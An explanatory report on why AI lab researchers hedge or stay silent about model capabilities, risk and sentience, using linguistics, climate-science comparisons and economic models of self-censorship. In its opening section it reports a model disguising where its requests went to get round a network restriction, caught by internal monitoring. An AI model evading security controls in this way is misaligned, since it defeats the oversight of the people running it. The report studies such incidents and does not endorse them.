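# Hedging and self-censorship among AI lab researchers

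## What AI lab researchers know and who relies on it

Researchers at AI companies often speak cautiously, and sometimes say nothing, about what their own models can do, how dangerous they are and whether they might be sentient. Hedging means weakening a claim with a word, a condition or a disclaimer. Self-censorship means withholding or softening a belief for fear of the consequences of stating it. People in every profession do both. Both matter more at AI companies because the staff see evidence that almost nobody else can see, on questions that lawmakers and investors now ask with some urgency.

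Most of the researchers this report covers work at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### What staff see first

Lab staff work with a model before the public hears of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its employees access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later it published the model's system card, a report on tests of the model's capability and safety. Anthropic wrote in it that the model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Even earlier, signs during training had suggested to staff that the model would be very capable, and the company held a 24-hour internal safety review, its first of that kind, before letting employees use it widely.

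AI labs keep some of their models internal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on a "Model 2" for coding and generating data and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The following month OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than the GPT-6 Astra it had just put on sale, had produced a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize math problems, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

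Staff also see what goes wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an episode that the company's internal monitoring caught. Mythos 5 got round a network restriction by disguising where its requests were going, with a note in its reasoning text that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls". Anthropic published this account with the model, but other problems take longer to become public. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The public learned of it in mid-August, and most press coverage led with something else, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

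A few outsiders can test a model, but they test only what its developer gives them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both tested Mythos 5.

### Three properties that no test settles

A contested property of a model is one that informed people dispute and no agreed test settles. Dangerous capability is an example. Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5 could stand in for the few specialists whose knowledge now limits the making of new biological weapons. It ran an exercise on a harmless related problem, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered strain of the rice-blast fungus. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of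 its threshold, because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Six teams are too few to settle the question. Testing more teams would help only partly, because there is no agreed standard for when a model can "substitute for an expert". Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. The older tests no longer distinguish between models. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on many of the objectively scored ones, so Anthropic had to rely on noisy performance trends and its own staff's accounts of what the model did well and badly.

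Risk is even harder to judge because it concerns an event that has not happened. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and repeated this reason in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. So a rating can rise because the raters are less certain. A year without a catastrophe would not show whether "low" was right.

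The third property is sentience, the capacity to have experiences. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, its answers seemed settled and content, but they also repeatedly included requests that the company check them against evidence of its internal states. Such checks are sensible because a language model learns to write from human text and its developers then train how it talks about itself, so a model with feelings and a model without any would probably give much the same report of contentment. However, there is no agreed list of internal signs to look for instead.

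### From a researcher to an official

Model 2 is a good example for tracing an observation from start to finish. The observation presumably began with employees who used the model, found it better at many of their tasks and told a colleague or a team lead. That was when they first had to choose how to describe what the model was better at and by how much.

Under Anthropic's policy, subject-matter experts then assess the evidence and draft a risk report. This is the lab's periodic written judgement of how much catastrophic risk its whole range of models poses, whereas a system card covers one new model. Colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. It then goes to the board. Before publication, the company may cut passages to comply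 with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, but it commits to disclosing the existence of each cut. The wording can change during drafting, commenting, approval and redaction.

Accounts written after a report is published can drop its qualifiers. The risk report called Model 2 "overall slightly more capable", as quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic had developed a model "more capable than" Mythos 5. In OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary that the OECD website labels as AI-generated, Model 2 "surpasses" Mythos 5.

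The summary left out the word "slightly". It also omitted the company's warning that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. According to the summary, Anthropic was withholding the model over misalignment and cybersecurity concerns, but the company had told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never means to release and that this was one of them. An official who read only the summary would think Model 2 was stronger and more alarming than the risk report had indicated, even though no researcher had exaggerated.

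The steps inside the company are harder to observe. When Anthropic prepared the Mythos 5 system card, it gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many of the internal Slack channels where staff had discussed the alignment tests. It asked the model whether the draft chapter on alignment misrepresented those discussions or left out anything important. The model wrote that the draft included every substantive concern it had found. It also wrote that the draft left out problems that staff had fixed during development, some detail that the company considered competitively sensitive, and the reasoning behind decisions that had made certain results worse. Anthropic published the review and added that its tone was perhaps slightly warmer than the model's own list of concerns merited. A company's own AI is a weak auditor of that company, but the exercise compared private discussion directly with public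 text, which outsiders can almost never do.

Summaries can also contain mistakes. The executive summary of the same system card initially gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low", and Anthropic corrected the error sixteen days later. A term can also change meaning between contexts even when its wording stays the same. In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on the order of existential threats or global destabilisation. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the Mythos Preview card that, for regulatory compliance, it uses a definition that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths.

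Officials have reason to care about what AI labs write, because parts of the law on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union draw on safety frameworks that companies first wrote for themselves, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Outside reviewers who see non-public material sometimes disagree with what a lab has published. After seeing such material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

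### The channels a researcher can use

Researchers may word the same belief differently in official documents and in other outlets. Internal chat has the smallest audience and no editor. A paper or technical report has co-authors and reviewers, who may argue over a single adverb. In an interview, a journalist chooses which of the speaker's words to print. A personal post has no editor, but it is public, so the employer can read it. Senior staff also write essays under their own names. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in one that no lab had solved alignment well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. An open letter is limited to wording that all its signatories can accept. Someone making a resignation statement no longer has the job to protect, but may still have money, contracts and friendships at stake.

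A researcher can speak publicly through several channels within a week. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted from an interview in which Coxon said that pressure to race forces a company to cut corners. Coxon has also claimed that insiders soften their words for the press.

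Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him in a separate post. Hubinger spoke for a group when he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," but he gave the odds as what "I personally think".

### What a personal probability of catastrophe means

That number was over 10% within the next decade. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), meaning how likely someone thinks it is that AI will bring about a disaster. Nobody has measured this probability, because there are no past cases to count. It is a personal estimate, not a lab's finding, even when the speaker runs the lab.

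The figures in circulation also refer to different outcomes and time periods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's figure has a deadline, which affects the annual risk it implies. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, while 10% with no end date could mean far less per year.

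Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that this condition will be met, an 80% chance of disaster if it is, and no chance of disaster otherwise. Her overall probability of disaster would be 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. A reporter could accurately quote either 80% or 24%, as long as the 80% figure included the condition.

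Axios observes that when people inside a lab give a 10% chance of catastrophe, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the same odds for the next generation of aircraft. The outsiders have a point, because someone deciding whether to board has to treat the risk as 10% even if the estimate comes from ignorance. But such an estimate is less stable, since a good argument or one bad incident might halve or double it, which would not happen to an estimate based on millions of flights.

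Two sincere statements can therefore look contradictory. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a forerunner of Anthropic's risk reports, in which they found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of its two internal reviewers. Eleven months later he gave his figure of over 10%. The report concerned the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while his figure covered whatever anyone might build over ten years. Comparing the two doesn't show whether he had softened his view in 2025 or inflated it in 2026.

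### The question

It can be hard to tell from a lab researcher's public statement how far it differs from what they privately believe, and in which direction. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Commentators treated it either as a communications blunder, in which he disclosed more of his belief than was prudent, or as calculated fear marketing, in which he claimed more than he believed. The post is consistent with both readings, and also with him answering a colleague honestly.

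Hedging and self-censorship are hard to detect because nobody can directly observe what a researcher believes. Outsiders can compare what one person says in two channels, or before and after leaving a company. They can also compare anonymous answers with signed ones and, occasionally, an internal document with its published version. These comparisons are useful evidence only if the question stayed the same and the person had not learned something new in between.

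## Hedging as honest uncertainty and as self-protection

Hubinger's post contained at least two hedges, "could" and "I personally think". Neither shows that he was holding anything back. Careful people and nervous people use the same hedges, so the wording alone rarely reveals the motive.

### What a hedge is

The term comes from linguistics. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". People rank a robin as a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken as a better example than a penguin, so Lakoff treated being a bird as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. The phrase "sort of a bird" fits a penguin but not a robin, which is fully a bird. Other hedges pick out particular criteria for membership in a category. Lakoff's example was that Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker but not "strictly speaking" one, since he met a formal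 criterion without holding the religious and ethical views typical of Quakers. An engineer who says a model "technically" passed a safety test will raise the suspicion that something important is missing.

Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, studied how academics hedge. He defines a hedge as a sign that a writer either is not committed to the truth of a claim or does not want to express that commitment categorically. A writer who hedges may therefore be unsure of the claim or quite sure of it.

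Hyland thinks academic writers hedge for three main reasons. They want to be precise, as when a biologist writes that X "may cause" Y because the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. They want to limit the damage if the claim is later proved wrong. They also want to show readers respect by offering the claim as an opinion that colleagues are free to reject. He warns that it is often impossible to find a single motive for a given hedge.

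A calibrated hedge matches the speaker's actual uncertainty. A defensive hedge makes a claim weaker than the speaker's belief in order to avoid blame or trouble. If a biologist writes "may" to protect her reputation but is also as unsure as the word implies, her hedge is still calibrated.

Hedges are common in ordinary scientific writing. In 26 articles from leading journals of cell and molecular biology, Hyland found that more than one word in 50 was a hedge. Across 56 articles from eight disciplines, the average was 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, with philosophy at 18.5 and physics at 9.6. Hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks from the same disciplines, because textbook authors mostly arrange claims that experts already accept. AI labs' technical reports are closer to research articles, since their claims are new and expert readers may refute them.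 A system card full of "may" and "suggests" is therefore poor evidence that its writers were afraid.

Polite phrasing can mislead readers even when the writer is not afraid. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a critic describes sending OpenAI comments on the essay before it was published. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, cut and reworded some passages but did not engage much with the arguments. The critic suspected that mild phrasing and points of agreement had made major disagreements sound minor, and then published blunter versions of the comments.

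### Kinds of hedge in lab speech

The most familiar hedges are probability words such as "could", "unlikely" and "very low". Saying that something "could" happen commits a speaker to almost nothing, since it means only that the thing is not impossible. But a frightening sentence is still frightening with "could" in it, so the word is as useful for getting attention as for avoiding trouble.

Conditions limit a claim to certain circumstances, as the "if" did in Christiano's prediction about superintelligence. Sometimes a claim's meaning depends mostly on its condition. In a 2025 online discussion, an OpenAI employee opposed any ban or pause on AI but would "happily support" a preemptive ban on "dangerous" superintelligence. The employee thought the odds of such a system killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny. Whether that ban would restrict anyone depends on who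 decides what is dangerous.

A personal-capacity disclaimer changes who is making a claim, but not how strong the claim is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit rather than a frontier lab, prints a typical one above *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, saying that pieces in the series "do not claim to speak for all of MIRI". Such a disclaimer may simply be accurate, but it also lets an employer tolerate a researcher's candour without taking responsibility for it.

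A company can do the opposite and leave out the individual. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that there were still limits to what it knew how to do safely. The post appeared under the company's byline with no named author, according to Fortune (2026), so readers could not tell which researchers held this view or how strongly. Scientists also leave themselves out when they write "the data suggest" instead of "I suspect". A mechanical engineer told Hyland that you use such phrases "to keep yourself out of the picture".

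Technical jargon can protect a speaker as hedging does, but without weakening the claim. "Self-exfiltration" is the field's term for a model copying itself out of its developer's control. In the same 2025 discussion, a lab researcher gave saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center" as an example of how to make an alarming remark hard for a journalist to turn into a hit piece. The technical term is more precise to a security engineer, but a newspaper reader may not notice that it refers to an escape.

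### What readers take probability words to mean

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. The board members had agreed on the wording even though they disagreed about the odds, and the same could happen when several executives approve a lab's risk report.

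Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings of such words. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" about 30%, give or take 10. "Unlikely" meant roughly one chance in four. Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for cases where they could give no odds, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted. They liked expressions such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them, and Kent considered this fudging. Wark surveyed the same vocabulary in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents and much disagreement about the rest.

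Much better evidence on ordinary readers comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has an official table that defines "unlikely" as less than 33% and "very likely" as more than 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how the public understands these terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the table separately or the numerical range next to each term.

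Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised the share of people who read the language as the panel did, but only from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's news summary *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Budescu also recommended changing the panel's table of terms to match how people already use the words, since its ranges for "very unlikely" and "very likely" were much narrower and more extreme than the public's.

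If people read statements about AI in the same way, a lab that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" will alarm them more than it intends, and a researcher who calls one "very likely" will alarm them less than intended. They may not, because one of the study's authors said that people's opinions affect how they interpret the terms, and opinions about AI may have different effects from opinions about the climate.

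Even a moderate misunderstanding can change a decision. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model will contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion. She tells an official that this is "unlikely", and he takes her to mean 30%. A safeguard that would remove the risk costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $500 million at 5% (0.05 × $10 billion), so the safeguard costs more than it saves, but at 30% the expected loss is $3 billion and the safeguard is worth buying. If she had meant 30% and he had heard 5%, he would have rejected a safeguard worth three times its price. Both are using the word correctly under the IPCC's table, which applies "unlikely" to probabilities below 33%.

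The gap widens when there are many risks. If an official hears of ten independent risks, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 30% each, it is about 97%. An employee survey that offers "unlikely" as an answer has the same defect.

### Three tests for a defensive hedge

A hedge is more likely to be calibrated than defensive if the speaker words it the same way for every audience, if the hedged claim could still turn out to be false, and if the speaker would bet at the odds it implies.

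A researcher who is simply unsure has no reason to sound more confident in private than in public. If a claim gets weaker as the audience grows, the public version probably contains a defensive hedge, and if it gets stronger, the researcher may be exaggerating. Vocabulary can change for innocent reasons, as it does between an article and a textbook, so it is better to compare the strength of the claims. Coxon wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios. His remark about pressure to cut corners, in the next day's interview, sounds more forgiving. But both statements can be true, and a journalist selected the second, so this is weak evidence that he softened his claim.

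Asking what would prove a statement false helps identify statements that sound bold but are hard to prove wrong. Pachocki wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how serious the stakes are. Hardly anybody defends racing at all costs, and it is difficult to imagine what would prove him wrong. His statement the same month that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep up full speed was riskier, because a lab might have shown that it had. Anyone who judged him by the milder statement alone would have underestimated what he was willing to say in public. Claims that a model is or is not conscious are also hard to prove wrong, however sincerely the speaker hedges them.

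Most public statements don't give the odds that a bet requires. Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is unhedged, but he could stand by it whether he put the danger at 1% or at 50%. The phrase "very low, but not fully negligible", in Anthropic's 2025 report on misalignment risk, could mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade is far more useful for betting than either statement.

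Even so, a bet on extinction is awkward because nobody could collect the winnings. One solution is to pay the pessimist now and have her repay the money later if everyone is still alive. Leaving ordinary interest aside, someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should accept $90 today in return for a promise to pay $100 at the end, since she sees only a 90% chance of having to repay it. The extra interest is about 1% a year. The rates borrowers will accept differ by more than that for other reasons, so her willingness to sign would not show whether she believed 10% or only 2%. A bet on a nearer event, such as whether the lab's next model will cross a named capability threshold by a given date, would reveal more.

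### A conditional sentence that readers dispute

The 2025 discussion was about whether safety researchers at AI labs should publicly oppose the race to superintelligence. An OpenAI researcher wrote that racing to build it "before we know how to make it not kill everyone" or cause other catastrophes seemed really bad, and added, "I wish we could coordinate to not do that." Other participants approved of the statement but then disagreed about what it meant.

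One reader took "before" to imply that nobody currently knows how to build superintelligence safely. On that reading, the labs should not be racing now, and the researcher supports efforts to stop them even if that takes substantial sacrifice. The reader thought that if the sentence meant less than that, it was too weak to mean much.

A sceptic who also worked at a lab accepted only that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment. Someone could think there is an even chance of solving it by the time human-level AI arrives, and so favour carrying on until then and stopping if necessary. People who oppose any government ban could also agree with the sentence, as could people who think that in practice labs should do nothing but race. The sceptic's main question was whether coordination would work at all, and saying "I wish" avoided it. It was also unclear how much labs would have to give up to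 coordinate, because they would give up far less in a pause of six to twelve months than in one of 20 years that might still fail.

The sceptic also said that the researcher's actual beliefs were stronger than the sentence, so they were disagreeing about how much a stranger could infer from it. The researcher said the same view had been stated loudly and repeatedly before, which is some reassurance that it wasn't softened for this audience. But "seems really bad" could hardly be proved false, and it gives no probability that anyone could bet on. The wording is consistent with a defensive hedge or with an honest attempt to find words that colleagues with very different forecasts could all support.

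Someone who worked on capabilities at Anthropic made a more informative statement in the same discussion. This person was about 70% confident that a global moratorium on AI capability progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo, and 80% confident if the pause began later. Their confidence would fall a lot if the moratorium did not cover improvements in hardware and algorithms. These are also hedges, but they show how sure the speaker is and what would change their mind. The OpenAI researcher's sentence leaves unclear whether the researcher would support a halt that started today and applied to OpenAI.

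### Reticence in climate science

Climate scientists have argued about excessive caution for much longer. James Hansen, then a climatologist at NASA, complained in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that his colleagues' restraint was hiding the danger from melting ice sheets. He recalled that a lawyer had challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas were likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued as usual. Hansen could not name one on the spot, although scientists in the field had sounded deeply concerned in conversation and by email. He acknowledged that he could not prove his own assumption that ice loss would double every decade, but he offered to bet $1,000 to a doughnut that it would be a far better guide than a linear projection.

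In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with outcomes and found that IPCC assessments had underpredicted at least some key features of global warming, and that overprediction was less frequent. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it partly to scientific norms of restraint, dispassion and moderation. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) attribute the IPCC's conservatism to its transparency about scientific uncertainty. If they are right, a report can understate a danger even when every hedge in it is honest.

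The usual reply is that caution protects credibility. The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In January 2010 the panel admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated, and its opponents used the mistake to attack the rest of its work. Scientists who understate a danger can revise the estimate upwards and keep most people's trust, but after a false alarm they may not be listened to again. This is a good reason to check alarming claims carefully. It is a less convincing reason to state them weakly once they have been checked, because doing so protects the scientist's reputation but can lead other people to prepare too little, for example by building a sea wall too low.

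It is less clear in AI than in climate science which statement is less dramatic. Someone who warns that the seas are rising is not advertising anything, but a lab that calls its model dangerously capable is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Lab staff may therefore feel pressure to exaggerate as well as to play down, sometimes about the same model. Brysse and colleagues could also compare old projections with later measurements, which is possible for forecasts of AI capabilities but not for a probability of extinction. Glaciologists at rival universities could measure the ice themselves, whereas hardly anyone outside a lab can examine a model it has not released.

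## Self-censorship and how silence sustains itself

Self-censorship is harder for outsiders to identify than hedging because it leaves no text to examine. Fear is only one of several possible reasons for a researcher's silence.

### What counts as self-censorship

A silence or a softened claim counts as self-censorship only if the speaker held back because they expected a social or professional penalty. The test is whether they would have stated the belief if that penalty had disappeared and nothing else had changed. By this definition, a defensive hedge is a mild form of self-censorship.

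Contractual secrecy differs from self-censorship if the person would keep the secret even when nobody could punish them for telling it. People who withhold dangerous technical detail do so to protect others, not themselves. Tact changes the wording of a belief but still conveys it. "I'd like to see more tests first" is tactful if listeners understand it as a no, but not if they take it as a yes. Someone who honestly disagrees has no belief to withhold. In the 2025 discussion about whether safety researchers should oppose the race to superintelligence, a sceptic who worked at Google DeepMind declined to call for a ban and asked readers to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis".

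Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can describe a shortcut for growing a pathogen. She reports that the model failed the test but leaves out the shortcut. She would leave it out even if nobody could blame her for printing it, so this isn't self-censorship. An engineer is censoring himself if he thinks a launch should wait but, because his promotion review is next month, says nothing when his manager asks for objections. A researcher tells a journalist that she opposes a pause in AI development because governments would run it badly. Her colleagues would have been angry if she had supported one, but she isn't censoring herself, because she would have given the same answer if they hadn't cared.

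A harder case is a researcher who thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and gives a conference talk about interpreting neural networks without mentioning the risk. He says the audience came for a technical talk, but he also knows his company's press office would have complained. Either reason might have been enough, and he may not know which one decided it.

Self-censorship also differs from saying something false. Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term "preference falsification", defines it as expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private (Econlib, *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The engineer who keeps quiet about the launch is censoring himself, but if he says he supports it, he is falsifying his preference. His manager might wonder why he is silent but has less reason to question an endorsement.

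None of this settles whether self-censorship is wrong. The political philosophy paper *Self-censorship for democrats* treats it as an "ordinary vice" that democratic societies have reason to tolerate.

### Why loyal members stay quiet

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Glenn Loury tries to explain how a group can keep its members quiet without a formal rule. He starts from the premise that listeners judge speakers as well as arguments, asking what type of person would say such a thing.

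He assumes that the people most faithful to a group's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing, and that the group shuns anyone who says certain things. Anyone who says them anyway probably cares less about belonging, so listeners have some reason to suspect that the speaker doesn't share the group's values. Loyal members foresee this suspicion and keep quiet. The people who still speak are then the ones who really are disloyal, which makes the suspicion more accurate.

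The effect can be strong. In a hypothetical lab of 100 employees, 90 believe in the mission and 10 have come to despise it. Thirty of the believers and all 10 of the others think a launch should wait. If they all speak up, 40 people object, and a quarter of them are hostile to the company. But if objectors lose their colleagues' goodwill, only three of the 30 believers still object, while all 10 hostile employees do because they don't value that goodwill. Ten of the 13 objectors, or 77%, are then hostile. A manager who assumes that objectors are enemies is now usually right, but only because 27 loyal employees expected him to assume this and stayed silent.

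People with moderate views have the most to lose from being mistaken for extremists. Loury compares them to people who hoard good coins and spend bad ones, because they keep their opinions to themselves. This makes public debate more polarised than opinion really is. A debate about AI could include people who think there is no danger and people who think it is near certain, but not someone who puts it at 5%.

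A good reputation doesn't always protect a speaker. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht pogrom in which he voiced the attitudes of ordinary Germans in the 1930s. He was a lifelong opponent of Nazism and nobody accused him of antisemitism, but he had to resign. One analyst thought he had trusted his reputation so much that he didn't use the subjunctive or any other grammatical device to distance himself from the words. Listeners can use such hedges to judge whose side a speaker is on, apart from anything the hedges convey about the evidence. Loury concedes that the case doesn't quite fit his theory, since the audience already knew Jenninger's values and may have punished him to deter others.

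The theory's weakest assumption, when applied to AI labs, is that the most faithful members most want to stay in good standing. Some safety researchers joined a lab because they thought the technology was dangerous, and they may be devoted to the lab's stated mission and also willing to annoy their colleagues. If enough of them speak up, managers will learn that an objection is not a sign of disloyalty.

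### Honest advisers and yes-men

People can self-censor without fearing ostracism. Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that an adviser may give misleading advice even if she cares only about good decisions and wants exactly what the decision-maker wants.

His model has two rounds. In each, the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser sees a signal that is usually right. In a lab, 1 could mean that a model is dangerous. The decision-maker, say an executive, suspects that the adviser might be biased and want him to act as if the truth were 1 regardless of her signal. After each round he learns the truth and revises his opinion of her.

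Suppose the adviser's signal is right 80% of the time and the executive starts with a 50% estimate of danger. A warning in the final round raises his estimate to about 75% if he is 90% sure that she is unbiased, but to only 60% if he is 50% sure. In general, a warning moves his estimate from 50% to (1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ), where λ is his confidence that she is unbiased and γ is the accuracy of her signal. An honest adviser who expects to have something important to say next year therefore has good reason to protect her reputation now.

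A warning damages an adviser's reputation for honesty. Suppose an executive expects an honest adviser to report what she sees and a biased one to warn every time. He starts out 90% sure that she is honest. If she warns him and is wrong, his confidence falls to 64%. If she warns him and is right, it still falls slightly, to 88%, because a biased adviser would have given the same warning. If she reassures him, he becomes certain of her honesty, even if she turns out to be mistaken. So she is tempted to reassure him even when she has seen signs of danger. In Morris's model, if she cares enough about the future, her advice conveys nothing, because the executive knows she would have reassured him whatever she saw.

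Morris also describes a harmless version, in which speakers change their words but listeners can still tell what they mean. If everyone at a lab wrote "some concerns" for "serious danger", and every reader knew it, no information would be lost. He adds that concern for reputation has benefits, because it restrains biased advisers and helps decision-makers identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm from self-censorship depends on the model's parameter values.

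A researcher may feel pressure to understate or overstate a danger, depending on which bias her listener suspects. An executive may worry about alarmists, so it is safer to reassure him. An outside safety group may worry that lab staff defend their employer, so she can protect her reputation there by giving a warning. She may be tempted to play down a danger at work and exaggerate the same danger among friends.

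Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, found that people may withhold even facts that anyone can check. If biased people are more likely to have looked for a particular fact, knowing it makes a person look biased. His remedy is for advisers to commit to a disclosure policy before seeing the result. A lab could promise to publish the result of a named test whatever it was, so that a researcher who reported a bad result would reveal nothing about her own leanings.

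Ordinary performance reviews create a different incentive. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. The firm wants them to work hard at finding things out, but if it can judge their findings only by whether the supervisor agrees, workers look competent by guessing what the supervisor thinks. A firm may do better to give up some performance pay in exchange for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports.

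Researchers' incentive to agree with their manager should be strongest when they report on contested properties of a model. A manager can check a claim that new code runs faster, but she has little besides her own opinion for judging a claim that a model might deceive its users or have feelings. The incentive exists even when the manager is not hostile to bad news, and a manager who is too alarmed will also get reports that agree with her.

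### How one person can change the outcome

In Kuran's theory, people also decide whether to speak by looking at how many others are speaking. If few people voice a doubt, each doubter thinks that hardly anyone shares it and keeps quiet too. But people who falsify their preferences by hiding a view "do not like to do it", as Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview. Many would speak openly if it became safe, which is why a regime that seemed popular can collapse within weeks and surprise nearly everyone.

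*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a mathematical model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks depend on how many others make it, and speaking up is such a choice.

Suppose 100 employees all privately doubt that a model is safe. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which leads the person with threshold 1 to speak. Then the person with threshold 2 speaks, and eventually all 100 have spoken.

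If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first employee still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the process stops with one speaker. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. If r(t) is the share of people speaking at one moment and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, the share speaking at the next moment is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r, which happens at 100% in the original group and at 1% after the change.

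An outsider would probably describe the first lab as in revolt and the second as content except for one eccentric critic. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The example shows that nearly everyone can stay silent even when private doubt is widespread, but it is not evidence that any particular silent lab is full of doubters, because a lab where 99 people had no doubts would look the same.

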